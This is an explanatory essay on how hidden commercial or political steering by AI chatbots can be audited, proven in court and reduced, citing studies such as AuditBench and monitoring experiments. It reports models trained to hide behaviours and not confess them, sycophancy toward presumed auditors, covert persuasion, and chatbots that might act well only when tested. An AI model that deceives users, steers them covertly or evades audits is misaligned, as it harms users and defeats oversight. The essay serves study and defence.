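The average effect of the steering may not settle one person's case either. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, about 407 of every 1,000 shoppers chose a sponsored book under concealed persuasion, compared with 224 on the search page. If the persuasion deterred nobody from choosing a sponsored book, it changed the choice of 183 of those 407 buyers, or 45%. In most civil cases in American and English courts, a claim must be more likely true than not, so a buyer with only these figures would narrowly lose.

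Under open persuasion, about 612 shoppers chose a sponsored book, and the persuasion accounted for 388 of them, or 63%. That share would pass the test, though many judges are reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone. A company that hides its sales pitch may therefore sell fewer sponsored books but be safer from claims by individual buyers.

A voter's case is even weaker. If half the city's voters would choose Ruiz anyway and a slanted assistant persuades another 1% of the city's voters to do so, it has changed the votes of only about 2% of Ruiz's supporters.

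### Comparing many conversations

An outside examiner can do what the shopper can't, which is to hold the same conversation many times and change one thing. This is a paired-prompt audit. For the mayoral race it could work like this:

1. Write a question that includes both candidates' records, then a second version that swaps the names, so that Dean has chaired the housing committee and Ruiz has run the construction firm.
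2. Put each version to the chatbot many times, always in a new conversation with memory switched off.
3. Have raters who don't know the purpose of the test record which candidate each reply favours.
4. Compare how often the replies favour Ruiz with how often they favour Dean when each has the same record.
5. Repeat the test with other wordings and other kinds of user.
6. If possible, run the same questions through a version of the chatbot without the suspected instruction.

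The number of conversations depends on the size of the tilt. For a comparison of two rates, p₁ and p₂, the standard formula is:

> n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose an untilted assistant recommends a certain book in 20% of conversations and a tilted one recommends it in 61%. The top of the fraction is 7.84 × (0.2379 + 0.16), or about 3.12, and the bottom is 0.41², or about 0.168. Dividing gives 18.6, so the examiner needs about 19 conversations per group.

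| Rate without the tilt | Rate with the tilt | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 19 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 21% | about 25,550 |

Finding a five-point tilt in an assistant's recommendations takes 2,180 conversations, which a program can easily hold but no ordinary customer would. Those conversations would show only what the assistant recommends. Testing whether its advice changes what people buy would take a similar number of people.

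The formula also assumes that the examiner chose the book in advance. An examiner who tests 100 books that the assistant treats fairly should expect about five false alarms, and must therefore repeat any suspicious result with new conversations. Asking one question 1,090 times reveals very little about how the assistant answers other questions.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs subjects with similar roles, such as Obama and Reagan, and asks models to argue for and against each. Examiners can't just swap the names of real politicians or religions, because the model already has information about them. In one example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when given the same request about Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack" and offered criticism of particular laws and movements.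 Each reply looks reasonable on its own, so the difference is apparent only when the two are compared.

An AI judge scored how evenly each model treated the paired subjects. Seven leading models scored between 25% and 47%, where 100% would mean the judge found no bias in any pair. Because a model could score well by hedging about everything, the researchers also scored how helpful each reply was.

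These scores are better at flagging a problem than at proving steering. The evenness score doesn't show which side the model described more favorably. Obama and Reagan did different things, so an accurate model should describe them differently. Phan and colleagues often could not tell leading models' answers to political questions from those of a model instructed to manipulate people covertly. That suggests the slant is real, but it also means that replies alone can't show whether anyone ordered it.

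### Who the chatbot thinks is asking

A chatbot may answer an examiner differently from a customer. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree, and collected 30,990 responses across all their tests. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the 500 most divisive questions, depending on the model. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the question began "As a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

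The researchers then asked the models who was probably asking when the prompt didn't specify. In 94% of replies, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the most divisive questions, 75% of replies also indicated that this person wanted to hear the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual audits partly measure how a model adapts to the presumed examiner. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and a voter asking for advice would look less like an examiner than someone posing multiple-choice questions. Still, a single phrase shifts the answers so much that an audit with one anonymous user could give a badly wrong picture of what a Republican in Florida sees.

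One remedy is to run the audit with many simulated users who differ in age, politics, religion and income. This takes many more conversations, and a short description of a user can't reproduce months of chat history. Volunteers can supply real histories, as the ChatGPT users in the Princeton election audit did, but they have to share private conversations and may not resemble other users.

### What an audit can miss

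A company can quickly replace a model, as Meta did between the two rounds of the Brazilian audit, so any finding applies only to the version and dates that the examiner recorded.

Steering is harder to detect when its trigger is rare. If an assistant slants one conversation in a thousand, an examiner needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one slanted reply, and a single odd reply would not prove steering. The trigger may be a particular kind of user, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. A developer could also make a chatbot behave well whenever it seems to be under test. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions only then.

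An audit can also find a difference that has a good explanation. One book may be easier for beginners, and a warning about shunning may fit one religion but not another, as in the study of religious advice by Israelsen and colleagues. Comparing the assistant with an untilted version of itself largely avoids this problem, because both versions deal with the same books and religions. But outsiders rarely have access to one.

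### Evidence inside the company

The company normally has a version of the chatbot without the steering instruction, or can make one by deleting a line from the system prompt. Among its other records, an old prompt can show the goal and the date it took effect, an advertising contract can show the motive, and a log can show what a particular customer read.

With these records, an investigator could approximate the conversation the shopper would have had without the instruction. They could run the shopper's logged question a thousand times with the instruction removed and count how often the same book comes first. The method works best for a single reply, because in a long conversation a different first answer would have led the shopper to ask different things next.

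Employees can reveal a scheme that no customer has noticed, because the engineer who wrote the chatbot's instructions knows what they were for. A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work, in several areas including consumer protection. It helps less when the bias came from the training data, because perhaps nobody at the company knows about it.

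To prove such steering, investigators would have to examine the model itself. In 2025, a team led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scores used to train it, and challenged four groups of researchers to find out what was wrong. The three groups that could study the model's internal workings and training data, as well as converse with it, succeeded, but the fourth, which could only converse with it, did not.

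Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this kind of game in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. Some of the behaviours resemble commercial or political steering: promoting itself when summarising information, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trying to make users emotionally attached. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

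With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by removing the usual chat format and having the model continue many different texts, which customers can't do in a normal app. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse. On the models hardest to investigate, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, much like a chatbot with a rare trigger. Ordinary questioning seldom revealed this behaviour. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

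A clean result from such an audit is therefore poor evidence that a model has no hidden goal. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger ones may do better. An official who already suspects that an assistant favours Ruiz also has an easier job than the investigator, which was not told what to look for. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by brief extra training may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely.

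### Likely effects and actual losses

How much of this evidence a case needs depends on who brings it. Authorities enforcing US or EU consumer law need to show at most a likely effect on consumers. The same is true of the AI Act's manipulation ban, except for its harm condition. An audit that finds a large tilt, together with a contract that explains it, could be enough to show that effect. These authorities do not have to identify the 183 buyers.

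Someone suing for fraud in the United States normally has to prove that they relied on the deception and lost something as a result. The shopper can easily show that they followed the recommendation. They will find it much harder to show that they would have chosen another book if the assistant had disclosed the payment, and harder still to put a dollar value on the difference. Suing as a group helps with the cost of a case, but American courts are most willing to infer that all the buyers relied on a claim when they all saw the same one, and an assistant writes a different reply for each person. The buyers' best answer is that the company withheld the same fact from all of them.

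European courts have sometimes accepted evidence about a group in place of evidence about an individual. According to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, the court let national judges infer both a defect and its effect from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without a scientific consensus. An audit could similarly provide group evidence by showing that an assistant biased its answers to everyone who asked about astronomy books, but it would not show whether the bias changed a particular buyer's decision.

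### What researchers may demand from ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act may soon give outsiders some of the companies' internal evidence. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to elections and fundamental rights, among other things.

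*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data under Article 40(4) to study these risks. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) gives other researchers access to data that is public on the service's interface, but this will not help much when the evidence is in private conversations.

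OpenAI must also publish a repository of its advertisements. An examiner could use the dates of a publisher's campaign to test whether payment changes ChatGPT's answers, by comparing the answers from before, during and after the campaign. But the repository would not list a secret payment for a better description.

The new duties also include a yearly independent audit, but the companies choose their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*).

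It is uncertain how far this applies beyond web search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that a request to name the candidates in a local race should fall under the law, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The slanted reply about Ruiz could fall inside or outside the law, depending on whether ChatGPT searched the web before answering.

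Vermeulen and Lemoine see a way around this, because the law requires OpenAI to assess risks from "related systems", and the chat function is arguably one. The German legal scholar Tobias Mast thought the classification defensible but noted that the Commission had published only a brief press release, not the decision itself (Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*). The broader reading seems more sensible, since users don't experience search and chat as separate products, but OpenAI may well challenge it when a researcher first asks for chat logs.

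### What the new product liability law leaves out

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives individuals much better tools for proving a case. It revises the EU's rules on defective products and applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even when the software is free.

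Someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the evidence it holds, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can rebut these presumptions. The three-year limit for suing starts only when the injured person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. This helps people who discover the steering late, although the right to compensation normally expires after ten years regardless.

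However, the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so someone who developed a depressive illness after a companion app discouraged them from seeing friends might have a claim. A traveller whom an assistant steered to an overpriced flight would not, because they lost only money. The directive doesn't cover a changed vote or religion either. A product is also defective only if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a biased book recommendation isn't unsafe in any ordinary sense.

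### Should the company have to prove its innocence?

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on a company's fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in the European Parliament that October in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules, parts of which don't yet apply. In an interview that month, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal.

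Reviving the 2022 text would do little for people a chatbot steered without their knowledge. That text would have let courts presume that a company's fault caused the AI system's output, but claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. This is the harder step when the output is a recommendation and the damage is a choice the person is happy with.

The case for going further and putting the burden of proof on the company is that it holds the prompts, contracts and logs, and can run the comparison that no one else can. Companies would also no longer benefit from keeping poor records. The main objection is that no company could prove that its chatbot never leans. Every model in the studies of politics and religion leaned in some direction, so a general presumption of steering would expose all of their developers to lawsuits, including those who had tried hardest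 to be fair. Uttar Pradesh's conversion law, which makes the accused prove that a conversion was lawful, is a warning that officials can use such a rule against people they dislike.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The burden of proof would shift to the company only after an independent audit had found a tilt of a certain size in repeated tests. The company would then have to hand over its instructions and contracts and run the untilted comparison. It could escape liability by showing an innocent cause, such as that the recommended book suits beginners better. EU consumer law already shifts the burden in a smaller way, because courts can require a trader to prove its factual claims. A company that advertises impartial recommendations could therefore have to show that they are impartial.

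Even then, a court would have to decide whom to compensate. Suppose the sponsored book cost $2 more than the alternatives. The 183 of 1,000 shoppers who were steered to it would have lost $366 in total, but if the court presumed that all 407 buyers were victims, the company would owe $814. Paying each buyer 45% of the loss, or 90 cents, would bring the total back to $366, but most of the money would go to people who would have bought a sponsored book anyway. Nobody would sue for 90 cents, so a consumer organisation would have to bring the claim for all of them. A court could not put a price on a changed vote or a conversion this way, and a presumption could support at most an order to stop the steering.

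## Which safeguards reduce hidden steering?

Lawsuits and court orders come after the steering has happened. Some safeguards could take effect earlier, but they differ in whether they work when users don't notice the steering, whether anyone has tested them, and what they cost.

| Safeguard | Works if the user notices nothing? | Tested on people? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about the chatbot's motives | Only if the user reads the warning | Yes, on political topics | Weakens accurate advice too |
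| Training users | Unclear | Two small studies | Users' time |
| Second AI that raises alerts | Yes, in one small study | Yes | False alarms, less privacy |
| Keeping promotion away from the model | Yes | Indirectly | Advertising income |
| Publishing system prompts | Only if someone reads them | Yes, when shown on screen | Penalises honest operators |
| Describing options on equal terms | Yes | Indirectly | Equal treatment of unequal options |
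| Duty of loyalty | Yes, if someone enforces it | No | Disputes about users' interests |
| Cooling-off period | Mostly not | No | Delay |
| Licences for high-stakes advice | Yes | No | Fewer services |

### Warnings about the adviser

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether a warning about bias makes a chatbot less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each discussed it for three rounds with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the view most academic economists hold. Beforehand, a quarter got no message, a quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts, and half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Half of that last group also read about Sam Altman's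 political donations and statements, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message. The partisan warning cut persuasion by 23%, to a drop of 0.93 points, and the version with the photograph cut it by 28%, to a drop of 0.86 points. The general caution made no detectable difference. People who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more.

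A warning can reduce a chatbot's political influence without naming the side it will argue. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut political persuasion by about 48%. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable additional effect. This general warning may have worked when DiGiuseppe and Robison's did not because it mentioned motives, while theirs described bias as a flaw that developers try to fix. But the experiments also used different topics and models.

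*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides better evidence that disclosing a chatbot's motives reduces its influence. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The plain label added little new information, because at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to an AI.

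The "Sponsored" label in the book experiment may have had less effect because it drew attention to a product instead of the adviser's motives. That can't fully explain the difference, because those shoppers had also read that the chatbot would promote some books. People may also have political positions to defend, unlike shoppers who have no favourite book. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that their disclosure worked better on people who initially opposed the policy.

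The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. The label removed about 17% of the extra sponsored choices that open persuasion produced, but given the margin of error, the true figure could be about 44%, which would be close to the political results.

The main drawback of warnings is that they also weaken good advice. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 34.4% of people who got no warning gave up their misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those who got the strongest warning. A health service's chatbot that corrects myths about vaccines could lose influence in the same way. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of general trust in AI, but they didn't test whether warnings weaken useful persuasion. Warnings may also become less effective as people get used to them. The chatbots in all three studies argued at length for one side, so the results don't show whether a warning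 helps against a slight slant.

### Training users, and a second AI

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants played the part of a language model in training, for example by choosing which of two replies it should give. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels, giving priority to those marked "Featured". Among 274 participants, training lowered the odds of doing what the chatbot steered them to do by 42%, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 66%. The conversation came soon after the training, so the study doesn't show how long the protection lasts. Fewer trained participants gave to charity, too, though the groups were too small to rule out chance.

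Live alerts may work better than lessons. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 Americans planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or added things they hadn't asked for. For some, a second model monitored the conversation, and a cartoon dog barked and asked a question whenever the model detected such a tactic. These alerts cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Lessons beforehand cut it to about 60%, a difference that could be chance with only 30 people per group. Making people type an answer to each alert didn't help further.

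Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, and alerts from the second AI didn't detectably change that. The second AI therefore seems to have protected people who still couldn't point out the steering. But it also raised about four alerts per person on the 18 replies where the researchers had planned no manipulation.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. In the study, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging them toward risky financial decisions. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's goal without tags, but only 3.3 points when tags on the replies identified its tactics and hidden aims. The tags came from the chatbot's own plan, which a real manipulator would not share. When the researchers tried an AI classifier that saw only the text, its labels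 barely agreed with those of two human raters, who agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% reduction is therefore what a nearly perfect detector, which nobody has, might achieve.

A second AI that reads only one conversation sees no more of the exchange than the user does, so it could also easily miss that the reply about Ruiz left out the 400 finished flats. It might find the omission by searching the web or asking another company's assistant, but either way another company would see the user's question.

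### Keeping promotion out of the advice

Removing a company's reason to steer users protects them whether or not they notice the steering. In the book experiment, listing the sponsored book first had little effect unless the chatbot also argued for it. Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to separate recommendations from commercial goals.

The separation has to cover everything the model processes, not just its instructions. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written clinical cases. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. This suggests that labelling an advertisement doesn't stop it from influencing the model, though the test didn't measure what doctors or patients did with the answers.

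OpenAI promises this kind of separation under the heading "answer independence", though the audit by Friedler and colleagues didn't test whether payments change the answers. A company that adopts separation gives up whatever advertisers would pay for a place in the answer, although it could still sell ads beside the answer. Ads help to pay for free use, and OpenAI gives free users who opt out of them fewer messages a day. Separation doesn't prevent steering that comes from a developer's own political preferences or from bias in the training data.

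A bookshop can't separate advice from promotion in this way, because its chatbot exists to sell books. A rule could instead require the chatbot to describe the options on equal terms. In the book experiment, models told to persuade wrote 67 more words about the sponsored book than about each alternative, and 29 more when they were hiding their intent. A program could check for such gaps across thousands of replies without surveying customers. But options are often unequal, and a chatbot that must describe a dull book as warmly as a good one gives worse advice.

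Banning particular techniques, such as criticising rival products, could also block true statements. Models can then switch to techniques the ban does not cover, as the booking model trained by Williams and colleagues did.

Publishing system prompts takes little work, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment comes closest to testing it. But they showed people the instructions just before the conversation, while few voters will look up a file on GitHub. An operator could also publish a false version, so the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. After seeing the instructions, their participants judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. Honest operators would therefore face a backlash that dishonest ones could avoid by hiding their instructions. Independent audits could make this harder without relying on users,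 though they are expensive, require access to company records and can miss steering that happens only under rare conditions.

### Developers' own political rules

OpenAI's usage policy, revised in October 2025, bans using its models for political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids them from steering users to pursue an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or omission. The tilted reply about Ruiz would break that rule. Anthropic trains Claude to treat opposing political views even-handedly, and reported in November 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on its own test of even-handedness.

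Outside tests have produced less favorable results. In August 2023, The Washington Post found that ChatGPT would write campaign messages aimed at particular groups of voters, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. In the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, models from four companies refused only once to argue the side the researchers had assigned. The experiments were research, not campaigning, but they suggest that a ban on campaigning does little unless the company checks who is using its models. In Phan and colleagues' test of even-handedness, all seven leading models scored below 50%. Anthropic's test is different, so the scores don't contradict each other, but they show how much the result depends on who designs the test. ChatGPT did better on a narrower measure in the Princeton audit, where it almost never told people how to vote.

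A company can also change its own rules at any time. If a developer secretly wanted Ruiz to win, only its own staff would be enforcing its neutrality policy.

### A duty of loyalty

The law requires some advisers to put their clients' interests first. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that chatbots should meet a standard like the one for lawyers, surgeons and investment managers, because people trust them with similarly private matters. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies four such duties to developers: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty would forbid developers from putting their own interests, or an advertiser's, above the user's. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a company could breach this duty by giving an AI agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

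The duty's main advantage is that it can protect people who are satisfied. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), the agent for the buyers of a Monte Carlo hotel had taken a €10 million commission from the seller without properly telling them. The UK Supreme Court held that the money belonged to the buyers, who didn't have to show that they had overpaid for the hotel. If the same rule applied to a chatbot, its developer would have to give up the publisher's payment, and courts wouldn't need to work out which shoppers the chatbot had steered.

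A North Carolina bill introduced in May 2026, *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026), includes a weaker duty. It would forbid companies to design chatbots that influence users toward results "against the best interests" of those users. Someone who enjoys the sponsored book would have trouble using that rule, because it depends on how the choice turned out, not on the hidden payment.

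*AI Companions Risk Over Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists an earlier North Carolina proposal for a duty of loyalty among measures the think tank considers too sweeping. The objection is strongest for votes and religion. A lawyer can ask what a client wants from a case, but a developer with a duty to serve a voter's best interests might have to decide which candidate would serve them. A duty to avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest would leave that decision to the voter. It would also allow useful persuasion, such as a health chatbot urging someone to take their medicine, as long as nobody had paid for the advice. But it wouldn't cover unintended bias unless the duty of care also required developers to test for it.

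Most state laws take a different approach. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that these laws focus on disclosure, minors, crisis procedures and false claims to offer licensed professional services. A pending New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as consumer products, and companies could be liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). That liability would not help a contented user, but the bill's limits on using chat logs for advertising and profiling would.

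### Delays and stricter rules for lasting decisions

Cooling-off periods give people time to cancel a purchase. EU consumers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, and an FTC rule gives Americans three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. These rules help when the pressure to buy fades after the salesperson leaves, but they are less useful against hidden steering because shoppers who don't notice it have no reason to cancel.

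A delay might protect opinions better, since most of the AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of debaters had faded months later. But few decisions can wait that long, and voters can't take back a secret ballot. Many religions already ask converts to prepare for months, but a compulsory delay like Uttar Pradesh's can expose converts to outside pressure.

A chatbot could instead have to meet stricter rules before it gives advice on decisions with lasting effects, such as medical treatment. The North Carolina bill would require a licence for any chatbot that deals substantially with health information. The operator would have to prove the chatbot's effectiveness in peer-reviewed controlled trials, pay for a yearly outside audit and let inspectors examine the model and test its replies. Inspectors might then find a drug company's influence that no patient had noticed. But the cost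 could lead companies to stop their general assistants from answering health questions, and some people would lose advice that would have persuaded them to see a doctor.

A government could use the same approach for pensions, but in the United States, requiring a licence to discuss politics or religion would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. The evidence for strict rules on political chatbots is also weaker. Velez and colleagues argue that a company could change people's views much only by persuading them openly, which would be easier to regulate. Their argument may not apply to voters who ask a chatbot for advice.
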